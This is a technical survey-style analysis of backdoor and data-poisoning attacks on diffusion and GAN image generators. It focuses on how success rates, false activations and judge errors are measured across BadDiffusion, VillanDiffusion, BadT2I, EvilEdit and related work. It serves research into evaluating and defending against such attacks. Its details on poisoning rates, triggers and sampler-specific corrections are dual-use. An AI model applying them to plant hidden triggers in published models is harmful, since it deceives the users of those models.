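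If this account is right, a poisoned diffusion model should show the original BadNets behavior when used as a classifier. To classify a picture this way, one adds noise to it, has the model estimate the noise under each class prompt, and picks the class with the smallest error. Pan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. At 5% poisoning, the diffusion model assigned 97.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 100% for an ordinary classifier. At 1% poisoning, the figures were 62.4% and 99.4%. The backdoor worked in the usual direction, though the diffusion model was somewhat more resistant to it. Much of the reversal therefore comes from whether the model is used to generate images or to classify them.

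Pan and colleagues tested two variations to separate the effect of the captions from the effect of the square. When they changed captions without stamping any images, the model still produced wrong content for the target prompt, but without squares. They also tried a clean-label attack, which stamps images but leaves their captions correct and adds a slight disturbance designed to increase a classifier's error. This kind of attack can backdoor a classifier. The diffusion model picked up the trigger and amplified it, but every picture still matched its prompt. The disturbance had little effect on the diffusion model because it was learning to remove noise, not to classify images.

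The reversal makes this an odd backdoor, because an ordinary request for a garbage truck sets it off. The attacker doesn't need to be present, but can't hide the behavior from anyone who makes that request. Pan and colleagues still call the square the trigger, but it is better described as part of the target because the model produces it. Silent Branding, an attack that *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* describes, needs no input trigger. It places logos in training images, and the model then draws them even for unrelated prompts. An attacker who wanted to keep a backdoor made with poisoned data secret would need a target caption that ordinary users don't write, so the prompt would again have to contain trigger words.

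### What control over training adds

Pan and colleagues also compared their data-only attack with that of Zhai and colleagues, who put a trigger in the prompt and changed the training objective. Both attacks used the same 500 captioned pictures, half of cats and half of dogs, and both aimed to produce a cat together with a small patch. At 10% poisoning, the patch appeared in 38.4% of images from Zhai and colleagues' method and 24.8% from the data-only attack. At 50%, the figures were 87.6% and 76.0%. Zhai and colleagues' method also gave slightly better image quality, but data poisoning alone achieved most of the effect. Because the stronger attack used both a prompt trigger and a new objective, the comparison doesn't separate their contributions.

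At 10% poisoning, the data-only attack was much weaker on cats and dogs than on garbage trucks, where the square appeared in 73.4% of images. Much of the gap is probably due to the smaller share of poisoned images under the target caption. With two equally common classes, only about 9% of the images captioned as cats are poisoned at a 10% rate, compared with about 47% for the garbage truck.

The fixed captions may also have helped the attack. In the garbage truck experiment, every poisoned image had the same caption as every real garbage truck, and the test prompt was also that caption, so the network had only one string of words to associate with the square. Realistic captions vary, so the network would have to learn the association from what they have in common, and the other words might steer the image away from the square. Longer training would not necessarily make up for this, since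 Pan and colleagues found that it did not strengthen their attack and could make clean images worse. They used small datasets with one fixed caption or label per class, so their results don't show how well the attack would work with varied captions.

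## Measuring success when the target is a fixed image or distribution

When the target is a fixed image, every triggered input has one correct output, as in a classifier. Checking that output is harder, because a generated image almost never matches the target in every pixel. Researchers have to measure how much the two images differ and decide how small the difference must be to count as success.

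### Comparing two pictures

Mean squared error (MSE) compares pictures one pixel value at a time. For an output $a$ and a target $b$, each with $n$ pixel values,

$$\text{MSE}(a, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(a_j - b_j)^2$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, so does MSE, and an exact copy scores 0. MSE is low when the output has the right color and brightness at every position, but it doesn't depend on how the errors are arranged. Faint noise over the whole picture can score the same as one badly wrong corner. A perfect copy of a hat shifted a few pixels to the left scores poorly, because pixels are wrong both where the hat is missing and where it covers the background.

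The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two pictures and averages the results. For one pair of patches it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two patches. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when a patch is dark or flat. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. SSIM favors outputs with the same local pattern of light and dark as the target, and it largely forgives a slight change in overall brightness.

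LPIPS runs both pictures through a neural network trained to recognize images and compares the network's internal features at several layers. Its designers weighted those features to match human judgments of similarity. A lower score means the pictures are more similar. LPIPS tolerates small shifts and texture changes that a viewer would hardly notice, so it would suit an attacker who only needs the target to be recognizable. In the BadDiffusion experiments, however, Chou and colleagues used LPIPS only to measure how well a backdoored model repaired damaged pictures, and they measured specificity with MSE and SSIM.

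### Is 5% poisoning enough?

For each backdoored CIFAR-10 model, Chou and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures from triggered noise and computed their average MSE from the target. The table gives the results for one attack, which trains a clean model for 50 more epochs with a gray box as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target.

| Poisoning rate | Average MSE | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
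| 0% (clean model) | 0.241 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.00701 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.0000119 | 1.00 |

At a 20% poisoning rate, the model reproduces the hat almost perfectly. At 5%, its average error is still about two-thirds that of a clean model, which draws ordinary pictures. Chou and colleagues conclude that 5% is sufficient for an effective backdoor in most of their settings, but their figures do not support this if "effective" means that the trigger reliably produces the target. Across the ten combinations of trigger and target they tested this way, the average SSIM ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 at 5%, but was at least 0.92 at 10% and at least 0.98 at 20%.

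The claim is better supported for models trained from scratch on poisoned data. After 400 epochs at 5% poisoning, the hat attack reached an MSE of 0.0000032 and an SSIM of 1.00, and another target did nearly as well. A low poisoning rate can therefore be enough if training lasts long enough, although training from scratch differs from further training in more than length.

Interpreting these numbers requires the clean model's score, because MSE depends heavily on the target. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures have an average MSE of 0.106 from a target that Chou and colleagues call Corner, but 0.338 from a picture of a shoe. A score of 0.1 would therefore mean almost complete failure for Corner but considerable progress for the shoe. The gray-box attack scored 0.102 on the shoe at 5% poisoning, with an SSIM of 0.63. SSIM is easier to compare across targets because a clean model's SSIM is close to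 zero for every target in these experiments.

### The same model under another sampler

A fixed target does not guarantee a fixed result, because a user can choose among many samplers, the programs that carry out the denoising steps. BadDiffusion trains the network to overstate the noise by just enough for a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. Many faster samplers add none, so the picture depends only on the starting noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, worked out a correction for both kinds. Relative to the correction for a random sampler, the network has to learn one that is larger by the factor

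$$\frac{2}{1+\zeta}$$

where $\zeta$ is 1 for a random sampler and 0 for a deterministic one. A deterministic sampler gives the network's output only half the weight in the underlying equation, so the correction has to be twice as large.

The effect is easy to see with DDIM, a sampler whose randomness can be adjusted. The table lists MSE first and SSIM second for the hat attack on CIFAR-10, with a stop sign as the trigger and 20% poisoning.

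| Correction used in training | DDIM without randomness | DDIM with full randomness |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.236 / 0.01 | 0.0186 / 0.92 |
| VillanDiffusion, deterministic version | 0.0000389 / 1.00 | 0.146 / 0.06 |

Each backdoor works with one setting and fails with the other. An attacker who publishes a model does not control which sampler people use, so a specificity score describes a model and a sampler together.

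The poisoning rate an attack needs also varies far more than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. On that dataset, Chou and colleagues found that a rate of about 10% was enough for VillanDiffusion across a range of samplers. They also attacked a latent diffusion model of celebrity faces, with eyeglasses as the trigger and a cat as the target. At 70% poisoning, the average MSE was 0.372, barely below the clean model's 0.384. At 90%, it fell to 0.0003 with one of the samplers.

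### What an average hides

All of these scores are averages, so very different models can have the same score. Suppose one model produces an exact copy of the target 90% of the time and otherwise produces an unrelated picture with an MSE of 0.3, while another always produces a flawed version of the target with an MSE of 0.03. Both average 0.03. An attacker who needs an exact copy would want the first model, but one who needs a recognizable picture every time might prefer the second.

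The 5% result for the hat has the same ambiguity. Suppose each output was either an exact copy or an ordinary picture with the clean model's average error of 0.241. An average of 0.158 would then mean that 34% of outputs were copies. The average SSIM of 0.31 implies nearly the same share, so the figures are consistent with a backdoor that worked about a third of the time.

These results also fit another explanation. Chou and colleagues averaged them over three training runs, so one run may have produced a working backdoor while the other two failed. Elsewhere they report an MSE of 0.0735 and an SSIM of 0.675 for what appears to be the same setting, which would fit two successful runs out of three. If a third of the models work, an attacker can train several and publish the best one, but if every model responds to only a third of triggered inputs, the attacker has to keep trying with new noise.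 Separate results for each run, or a histogram of the errors, would show which explanation is correct.

VillanDiffusion's results on celebrity faces include a real pair of models much like the invented ones. With the eyeglasses trigger, the cat target and the DDIM sampler, the average MSE was nearly the same at 20% poisoning (0.00469) and 50% poisoning (0.00459), but the average SSIM was 0.95 at 20% and 0.41 at 50%. The model with 20% poisoning probably made near-perfect copies but occasionally failed to produce the cat, while the model with 50% poisoning left faint noise on most of its copies.

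Such noise lowers SSIM sharply where the target is smooth. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual value of $C_2$ is 0.0009. Noise with a variance of 0.0046 on a perfectly flat patch then lowers SSIM from 1 to about 0.0009 / (0.0046 + 0.0009), or 0.16, although it adds only 0.0046 to the MSE. This pair shows that SSIM and MSE do not always agree, although Chou and colleagues found that they followed the same trend in the BadDiffusion experiments.

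If the average error is very small, few outputs can have a large error. Because errors are never negative, an average of $m$ means that at most a share $m/\varphi$ of outputs can have an error of $\varphi$ or more. For the hat at 20% poisoning, at most 0.12% of outputs can have had an MSE of 0.01 or more. At 10% poisoning, the same calculation shows only that at least about 30% of outputs had an MSE below 0.01, though the true share was probably much higher. At 5%, the average is too large for the calculation to set any limit.

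### Turning an error into a success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) requires a yes or no for each picture. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues get one by counting an output as the target if its MSE is below a threshold $\varphi$. For $N$ triggered outputs $\hat x_i$,

$$\text{ASR}_\varphi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{MSE}(\hat x_i, x_{\text{target}}) < \varphi\,\right]$$

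where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This separates the two invented models, but the choice of threshold decides which of them looks better:

| Threshold $\varphi$ | 90% exact copies, 10% misses at 0.3 | Every output off by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

If a model produces either copies of the target or clear misses, its success rate is nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds $\varphi$. If all its outputs are somewhat flawed copies, a small change in $\varphi$ can move the rate from 0% to 100%. Reporting the rate at several thresholds would distinguish these cases.

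One of VillanDiffusion's results suggests a fairly generous success threshold. For a different type of diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues report a 70% success rate and an average MSE of about 0.107 with the hat as the target. If the 30% of outputs that failed had an average MSE of 0.241, like ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, they would contribute only 0.072 to that average. The successful outputs would then have had an average MSE of about 0.05, well short of exact copies. If the failures were further from the hat than ordinary pictures are, the successes could have been closer to it.

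A threshold that suits one target may not suit another. With $\varphi = 0.11$, many ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures might count as the Corner target, since their average MSE from it is 0.106. Few would probably count as the shoe. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each target, low enough that a clean model's pictures rarely count as that target.

### Targets that appear without the trigger

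The same threshold can also be applied to pictures from clean inputs. This gives the false activation rate, the share of trigger-free inputs that produce the target anyway:

$$\text{FAR}_\varphi = P\left[\,\text{MSE}(\hat x, x_{\text{target}}) < \varphi \mid \text{no trigger}\,\right]$$

Raising $\varphi$ never lowers the success rate or the false activation rate, so a loose threshold that makes the attack look more successful will also tend to produce more false activations. A high success rate is evidence of a working backdoor only if the false activation rate is much lower, because a model that produced the target for every input would have a perfect success rate even though its trigger had no effect.

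The text-to-image experiments in VillanDiffusion show that this can happen in practice. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce a fixed picture whenever a chosen word or phrase appeared at the end of the prompt. They left the text encoder unchanged and trained only a small set of added weights in the rest of the model. They used either Pokémon pictures or celebrity photographs, all with captions, as training data, and the target was a picture of either a hacker or a cat. For two of their ten triggers, the table gives the share of pictures that met the threshold without and with the trigger.

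| Dataset and target | "anonymous": without / with | "latte coffee": without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, hacker | 77.9% / 88.4% | 4.4% / 100% |
| Pokémon, cat | 17.7% / 22.9% | 11.2% / 99.2% |
| Celebrities, hacker | 2.0% / 80.9% | 1.8% / 100% |
| Celebrities, cat | 6.0% / 4.1% | 4.1% / 63.5% |

A backdoor's success rate can be high even when the trigger adds little. On the Pokémon data with the hacker target, 88.4% of prompts containing the trigger "anonymous" produced a picture that met the threshold, but so did 77.9% of ordinary prompts, a difference of only about 10 percentage points. With "latte coffee" the difference was more than 95 points. The Pokémon test set has only about 83 captions (a tenth of 833), but that is enough to rule out chance as the reason for so large a contrast.

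Chou and colleagues explain such failures by caption similarity, the cosine similarity between the text encoder's outputs for a prompt with and without the trigger. If the two outputs are nearly the same, the rest of the model receives nearly the same input for triggered and clean prompts, so it will produce the target about equally often for both. Adding "anonymous" changed the encoding little for the Pokémon captions, but more for the celebrity captions.

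This accounts for the small gap between the two rates on the Pokémon data, but not for their level. With the same captions and trigger, the hacker appeared for most prompts of both kinds, while the cat rarely appeared for either. It also doesn't explain the celebrity data, where "anonymous" worked for the hacker and failed completely for the cat. This attack may need a trigger that the encoder can distinguish, but such a trigger is evidently not enough.

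A clean model's picture can meet a loose threshold by accident, for example by sharing the target's plain background, so some false activations may not come from the backdoor. Testing the clean model against the same target would show how often this happens. The VillanDiffusion tables have a row that appears to describe the clean model, but its figures are identical for the hacker and cat targets. Two different targets are unlikely to give identical results, so the row is not a reliable baseline.

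### When many pictures are right

If the target is a distribution, such as all handwritten eights, comparing the output with one picture no longer works. Two well-drawn eights can differ in many pixels, so a good generated eight may have a large MSE from any one reference image.

Averaging the distance over all the eights makes matters worse. Let $Y$ be a random picture from the target distribution and $\mu$ the pixel-by-pixel average of that distribution. For any output $a$,

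$$E\,\|a - Y\|^2 = \|a - \mu\|^2 + E\,\|Y - \mu\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on the output, so the score is best at $a = \mu$, a gray blur of all the eights overlaid. Measuring the distance to the nearest eight instead avoids the blur, but a generator could then get a perfect score by copying one training picture every time.

Researchers therefore compare the whole set of triggered outputs with a set of pictures from the target distribution. In their attack on GANs, Salem and colleagues did this with FID, a statistic that compares image features across two sets of pictures, and called the result the backdoor error. In one experiment, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 had to produce handwritten digits when triggered. Its backdoor error was 4.6, about 3.4% worse than a clean GAN's score. The comparison with a clean GAN is necessary because even a clean generator of digits does not reach an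 FID of zero.

When the target was a single picture, Salem and colleagues returned to MSE, which was approximately 0. They also used MSE for their attack on autoencoders, where the target was the inverse of the input. For celebrity faces, the error was 0.0036, compared with 0.0031 when the same model rebuilt clean photographs, so the backdoored behavior was almost as accurate as the normal behavior.

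Rawat and colleagues measured success by target distortion, the distance between the generator's output for the trigger and the target picture. Because a single trigger vector produces a single output, one measurement describes the attack fully. An attacker could extend this measure to a distribution by assigning a target picture to each trigger vector in advance. But a generator would then score badly if it produced all the right pictures for the wrong vectors, even though the attacker might not care which vector produces which picture.

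FID does not require such pairs, but it is ambiguous in the same way as an average. A somewhat high score may mean that every digit is slightly malformed, or that most are excellent and a few outputs are not digits at all. The score is especially hard to interpret when the target is part of the model's normal output, as when Salem and colleagues made a celebrity-face generator produce only women when triggered. They compared these outputs with those of a clean GAN instructed to generate women, which shows how close the attack came to the best achievable result. Measuring how much the trigger changed the output would also require the FID between the model's untriggered faces and the same target, and that FID might already be fairly low.

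A classifier that labels each output can be used to calculate the attack's success rate. However, if the target is images of women, a generator that produced the same woman every time would score 100%, whereas FID would reflect the lack of variety.

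## Measuring success when the target is an object, style or concept

If a backdoor is meant to turn dogs into cats, measuring its success requires checking whether each image shows a cat instead of a dog. Pixel error and FID can't determine this. People could, but an evaluation can involve thousands of images, so researchers usually use another model as the judge. The judge makes mistakes, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge as well as on the attack.

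### Classifiers as judges

Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each target of their attack, BadT2I. For object swaps, they trained it to tell pictures of one object from pictures of the other, using MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with captions and object labels. It was more than 90% accurate. To train the patch classifiers, they pasted the attacker's patch onto COCO photographs. For the style classifiers, they had a clean Stable Diffusion model generate images from COCO captions with and without a style phrase. The patch and style classifiers were more than 95% accurate. Measured this way, the patch attacks succeeded on 88.5% to 98.8% of triggered prompts and the style attacks on 60.1% to 75.7%. The object attacks turned dogs into cats 65.8% of the time and motorbikes into bicycles 73.0% of the time.

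The object classifier was trained on photographs but scored generated images, where its accuracy may be lower. It also has only two classes, so it must pick one even when the image shows neither animal or something in between. The style classifier was trained on images that Stable Diffusion generated when prompted for oil paintings, which a person might not call oil paintings. Every new target needs a new classifier, which Lin and colleagues criticize as slow and inflexible.

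Using an existing classifier to measure success avoids the extra training. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that edits 2.2% of Stable Diffusion's parameters so that a trigger phrase such as "beautiful dog" has the effect of the word "cat". According to Lin and colleagues, the attack was scored with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into fine-grained classes. ImageNet has classes for particular kinds of cat, but no general "cat" class. In their own benchmark, Lin and colleagues therefore listed all the classes related to the target and counted a success whenever the classifier's prediction was on the list.

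This kind of classifier gives each picture a single label, so it may label a picture of a cat on a bench "park bench". When Lin and colleagues gave five backdoored models prompts without the trigger, the classifier recognized the requested object in only 48.5% to 54.0% of the images. Some of the other images may have lacked the object, but a classifier that misses close to half of ordinary objects will make most attacks look weak.

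### Similarity to a text

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on image-caption pairs so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. With $I$ for the image encoder and $E$ for the text encoder, the CLIP score of an image $x$ and a text $y$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{CLIP}(x, y) = \frac{I(x)\cdot E(y)}{\|I(x)\|\,\|E(y)\|}$$

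Researchers measure a backdoor with the target CLIP score, which rates how well the triggered image matches a text description of what the attacker wants, such as "a cat on a bench". Zhai and colleagues also compare the image with the user's prompt. A successful swap should raise the score for the target text and lower the score for the user's prompt.

Target CLIP scores stay far below 1. Struppek and colleagues gave 35 target prompts directly to a clean Stable Diffusion model, and the images scored 0.303 on average, so a backdoored model that reaches 0.30 is doing about as well as it can. The usual range also depends on the target. Chen and colleagues, who multiply the score by 100, report 20.7 for a style attack that succeeded every time and 23.2 for an action attack that succeeded 76% of the time. The score is therefore useful for comparing attacks with the same target, but not for comparing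 a style attack with an action attack.

The score also covers the whole sentence, so a failed attack may still score fairly well. For example, a picture of a dog on a bench has much in common with the text "a cat on a bench". Stable Diffusion 1.5 also encodes its prompts with the text encoder of the same CLIP model that Lin and colleagues use for scoring. If that encoder hardly distinguishes two descriptions, the generator may confuse them and the score may not reflect the error.

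### CLIP as a classifier

CLIP can also give a yes-or-no result. The researcher writes several candidate labels, computes the image's score with each, and picks the label with the highest score. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) uses this method with two labels. Its attacks misuse personalization, in which a user teaches a model a new subject from a handful of photographs. The attacker supplies mismatched photographs, such as pictures of a dog for the phrase "beautiful car". CLIP then sorts 100 generated images into cars and dogs, and the share labeled as dogs is the success rate. With 100 images, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

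Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, also count an attack as successful when CLIP assigns the image to the target's class. They tested six triggers from three attack methods, and all had success rates of 0.99 or 1.00 before any defense. The targets included a lightning strike, a blue boat and a Chow Chow, and the prompts described quite different things, so the images were easy to classify.

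One of the six triggers was VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee", with a cat as the target. Chew and colleagues measured 99% success. On the same kind of data, Chou and colleagues had measured 63.5% with their pixel-error threshold. A test that accepts any cat is much easier to pass than one that accepts only one picture of a cat, but the two groups also trained their own models, so the choice of test may not explain the whole difference.

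The measured success rate also depends on the list of candidate labels. If the only choices are "car" and "dog", even an unrecognizable smear gets one of those labels. Adding other labels allows the smear to get a different one, which may lower the measured success rate without any change in the images.

### Measuring before there is a picture

Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate suits text-driven generators, because the behavior of a backdoored generator is more qualitative than a wrong label. Their attack changes only the text encoder, so they could also measure its effect there. In their target prompt attack, all triggered prompts should receive nearly the same encoding, whatever the user wrote. They measure this convergence with a z-score:

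$$z = \frac{m_{\text{trig}} - m_{\text{clean}}}{v_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{trig}}$ is the average cosine similarity between the encodings of two different triggered prompts, and $m_{\text{clean}}$ is the same average for prompts without the trigger. The denominator $v_{\text{clean}}$ is the variance of the similarities between clean prompts. Because an ordinary z-score divides by the standard deviation instead, these values can't be read as a number of standard deviations.

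A high z-score means that the triggered prompts have similar encodings, but those encodings may not match the attacker's target. An encoder that mapped every triggered prompt to "a teapot" when the attacker wanted a cat could score just as well. Struppek and colleagues therefore also compute the similarity between each triggered prompt's encoding and the target prompt's.

Both measures don't always reflect the generated images. The encodings matched long, elaborate target prompts much less closely than short ones, yet the images for the long prompts had higher CLIP scores. Planting more backdoors in one encoder lowered the z-score, but even with 32, the triggers reliably produced the intended content. Measures of the text encoder also can't evaluate BadT2I or EvilEdit, which leave that encoder unchanged.

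### Asking questions about the picture

For their benchmark, Lin and colleagues wanted one judge for many kinds of target, and they chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both images and text. To measure ASR, GPT-4o answers one question about whether the target appears in the image. To measure the preservation success rate (PSR), it lists the other things the prompt asked for, writes a yes-or-no question about each, and answers the questions from the image. An image's PSR is the share of "yes" answers:

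$$\text{PSR} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

The instructions to GPT-4o include worked examples. One has the prompt "A young man holding a [V] cat on the street", where "[V]" is the trigger and the cat is the object the attacker wants to replace. Suppose the target is a dog and the model draws an old man with a dog on a street. The scoring then goes as follows:

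| Question | Answer | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|
| Does this image contain any dog? | Yes | ASR |
| Does this image contain any man? | Yes | PSR |
| Does this image contain any young man? | No | PSR |
| Does this image contain street? | Yes | PSR |

The attack succeeded on this image, so its ASR is 1. Its PSR is 2/3. The reported rates are averages over all the images.

This method adapts to a new target with a change of wording, and it checks the rest of the prompt, which the classifiers don't. But none of the questions concerns the word "holding", so the man could be standing ten feet from the dog. Two of the three questions depend on the man, so a picture without one would fail both. In another example, about three black dogs running on a beach, the instructions exclude the dogs and everything that describes them. That leaves only the beach, so a picture of one white cat on a beach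 would get a perfect PSR.

The evaluation also does not check whether the original animal is gone. For an attack that replaces dogs with cats, GPT-4o checks for a cat, and the PSR questions leave out the dog. A picture with both animals therefore counts as a successful replacement. Adding the question "Does this image contain any dog?" would distinguish replacing an object from adding one.

GPT-4o also writes and answers the questions in the same run, so it might score two attacks on the same prompt using slightly different questions. Writing the questions once for each prompt and reusing them for every model would remove this source of variation.

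### Five attacks, several rankings

Lin and colleagues used these judges to compare five attacks that make Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate cats instead of dogs. Two of the attacks use the personalization methods Textual Inversion, which learns a new word vector, and DreamBooth, which retrains the model. The target CLIP scores are again multiplied by 100.

| Attack | ASR by GPT-4o | ASR by ImageNet classifier | Target CLIP score | PSR |
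|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target prompt attack | 96.8% | 95.4% | 23.88 | 5.5% |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 76.3% | 19.82 | 30.3% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 26.68 | 85.3% |
| DreamBooth | 51.3% | 43.3% | 21.72 | 60.2% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 24.8% | 24.90 | 82.2% |

The best attack depends on the measure. The target prompt attack of Struppek and colleagues has the highest ASR by either judge and the lowest PSR. Its low PSR is largely by design, since the benchmark gave it the target prompt "A photo of a cat", which omits other details such as a bench or a beach. EvilEdit has the highest target CLIP score and the highest PSR, but it produces a cat much less often. BadT2I has the lowest ASR by both judges and ranks second on target CLIP score and PSR. Its CLIP score is higher than that of the target prompt attack although it produces fewer than half as many cats, presumably because its pictures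 show more of what else the sentence describes.

EvilEdit's ASR is about 10 points higher than DreamBooth's when measured by GPT-4o, but about 6 points lower when measured by the ImageNet classifier. The benchmark's figures suggest that this reversal is related to PSR. The classifier's ASR is 99% of GPT-4o's for the target prompt attack, 86% for Textual Inversion, 84% for DreamBooth, 62% for BadT2I and 61% for EvilEdit, and PSR rises across the attacks in the same order.

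A classifier that returns one label would produce this pattern. It can easily label a picture that contains only a cat, but if the picture also contains a man, a sofa and a bicycle, it may return one of those labels instead. If so, the classifier gives lower scores to attacks that preserve the rest of the prompt, which is what the attacker wants from a partial target. Five attacks are too few to confirm this explanation, and some of the gap may come from GPT-4o reporting cats that aren't there.

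PSR is hard to interpret alone because a backdoor that never works preserves the prompt very well. When Lin and colleagues repeated BadT2I's object attack on Stable Diffusion 2.0, its ASR fell from 40.3% to 8.3%, and its PSR rose from 82.2% to 92.0%. Most of the Stable Diffusion 2.0 images probably showed the scene the user requested, including the dog.

An attacker who wants a cat in an otherwise unchanged scene needs both at once. One way to measure this is to give an image its PSR if it shows the cat and zero if it doesn't, and then take the average, $J$. The separate averages don't determine $J$, but they limit it:

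$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR} + \text{PSR} - 1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(\text{ASR}, \text{PSR})$$

$J$ is between 46% and 61% for EvilEdit, 22% and 40% for BadT2I, 19% and 30% for Textual Inversion, and 2% and 6% for the target prompt attack. EvilEdit is therefore better than the other three by this measure, if GPT-4o's answers are right. DreamBooth's range, from 12% to 51%, overlaps EvilEdit's, so the two could be tied. Since GPT-4o scores ASR and PSR on the same image, a benchmark could report $J$ directly.

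The choice of metric matters less for some other targets. For a black-and-white style, BadT2I reached an ASR of 91.3% and a PSR of 90.7%, while Struppek and colleagues' target attribute attack reached an ASR of 96.3% and a PSR of 65.9%. BadT2I's patch attack reached an ASR of 99.6% and a PSR of 89.7%. The patch puts the same pixels in the same corner each time, so researchers can check for it without a judge by computing the pixel error there.

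Pan and colleagues had tested their data-only attack with one fixed caption per class. When Lin and colleagues used more varied captions, they found the patch in only 34.1% of images. They suggest that the richer captions made the attack less effective. However, GPT-4o answered "yes" to only 19.5% of the questions about this model's images from clean prompts, compared with 84.5% for BadT2I's patch model. Training had damaged the model in general, so the low patch rate doesn't measure the backdoor alone.

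### The same attack in different hands

BadT2I's success rates vary widely between its original paper and the benchmark. The paper reports its highest rate for an object swap, 73%, with motorbikes and bicycles, but its 65.8% for dogs and cats is the figure to compare with the benchmark.

| Judge | Generator | Dog to cat | Black-and-white photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for the target (original paper) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 65.8% | 75.7% |
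| GPT-4o (benchmark) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.3% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet classifier (benchmark) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24.8% | not reported |
| GPT-4o (benchmark) | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 8.3% | 89.8% |

The object result falls by 15.5 points when only the judge changes, from GPT-4o to the ImageNet classifier, and by 32 points when the generator changes but GPT-4o remains the judge. The drop from 65.8% to 40.3% is harder to explain because the judge, the generator and the training all changed. Zhai and colleagues trained for 8,000 steps with 16 images per step. The benchmark also used 8,000 steps, but its listed settings amount to 4 images per step on a single processor, so its model may have been trained on only a quarter as many images. The object attack in the original experiments kept improving until about 8,000 steps, so the benchmark's version may be undertrained.

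Undertraining can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark used the same small number of images per step for the style attack, and that attack's success rate was 15.6 points higher than in the original paper. A black-and-white picture may be easier for GPT-4o to identify than for the classifier, or the attack may have worked better on the newer generator. Scoring one set of images with both judges would show whether the choice of judge explains the increase.

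EvilEdit's results differ even more. Wang and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%, while the benchmark found 37.1%. Both used the same general kind of judge, so the type of judge can't be the main reason for the gap. The 100% figure is the best of several results, and the benchmark's prompts may have been harder than the original ones.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An invented example shows how much the choice of judge can affect the measured success rate. Suppose a backdoored model produces 1,000 triggered images, of which 600 show a cat. Judge A recognizes 90% of the cats and wrongly reports a cat in 10% of the other images. Judge B recognizes only 60% of the cats but wrongly reports one in only 2% of the other images.

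| | Cats recognized | Cats wrongly reported | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 540 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 58.0% |
| Judge B | 360 of 600 | 8 of 400 | 36.8% |

The true rate is 60% in both cases. The two judges differ by about 21 points on the same images, nearly as much as GPT-4o and the ImageNet classifier differ on EvilEdit.

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple. Let $\pi$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real targets that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of other images that it wrongly counts. The measured rate $q$ is then

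$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For Judge A this is (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60, and for Judge B (0.368 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.60. If the classifier behind BadT2I's original result was wrong about 10% of the images of each kind, the same correction would turn the measured 65.8% into a true rate of about 70%, and a clean model that never drew a cat would appear to have an ASR of 10%.

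The correction also magnifies random error, because it divides by $s - f$. For Judge B, the margin of error grows by a factor of about 1.7. A judge for which $s$ and $f$ are nearly equal can't be corrected, because its answers hardly depend on the picture.

To estimate $s$ and $f$, researchers need people to label some of the images. These images should come from the attack being tested, because a judge that easily recognizes a cat in a portrait may miss one in a crowded street. Another method avoids estimating the two rates separately. People label a random sample of the triggered images, and the researcher subtracts the judge's rate on that sample from the human rate, then adds the difference to the judge's rate on all the triggered images. If people find 120 cats in a sample of 200 and Judge B finds 74, the difference is 23 points, and the corrected rate is 36.8% + 23% = 59.8%.

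Lin and colleagues report no such comparison between GPT-4o and human raters. GPT-4o gives higher values than the ImageNet classifier, which they take as a sign that it uses more of the picture. That may be right, but a judge that answers "yes" too often would also give higher values. The classifiers of Zhai and colleagues were checked against human labels, but only on COCO photographs, not on the generated images they had to score.

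Groups of raters disagree about concepts such as "offensive", so $s$ and $f$ depend on who labeled the images, and the corrected rate is the share of images that this panel would call offensive. A commercial language model may also refuse to evaluate explicit images. Dropping those images from the count would bias the ASR downward, because they are probably the attack's successes.

### What to compare the rate with

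A success rate needs reference points, even with a good judge. Three other runs provide them:

| Model | Prompt | What the judge's "yes" rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | With the trigger | How often the target appears, or seems to appear, without a backdoor |
| Backdoored | Without the trigger | False activations, plus the judge's false positives |
| Clean | Rewritten to ask for the target | The rate a successful attack could be expected to reach |

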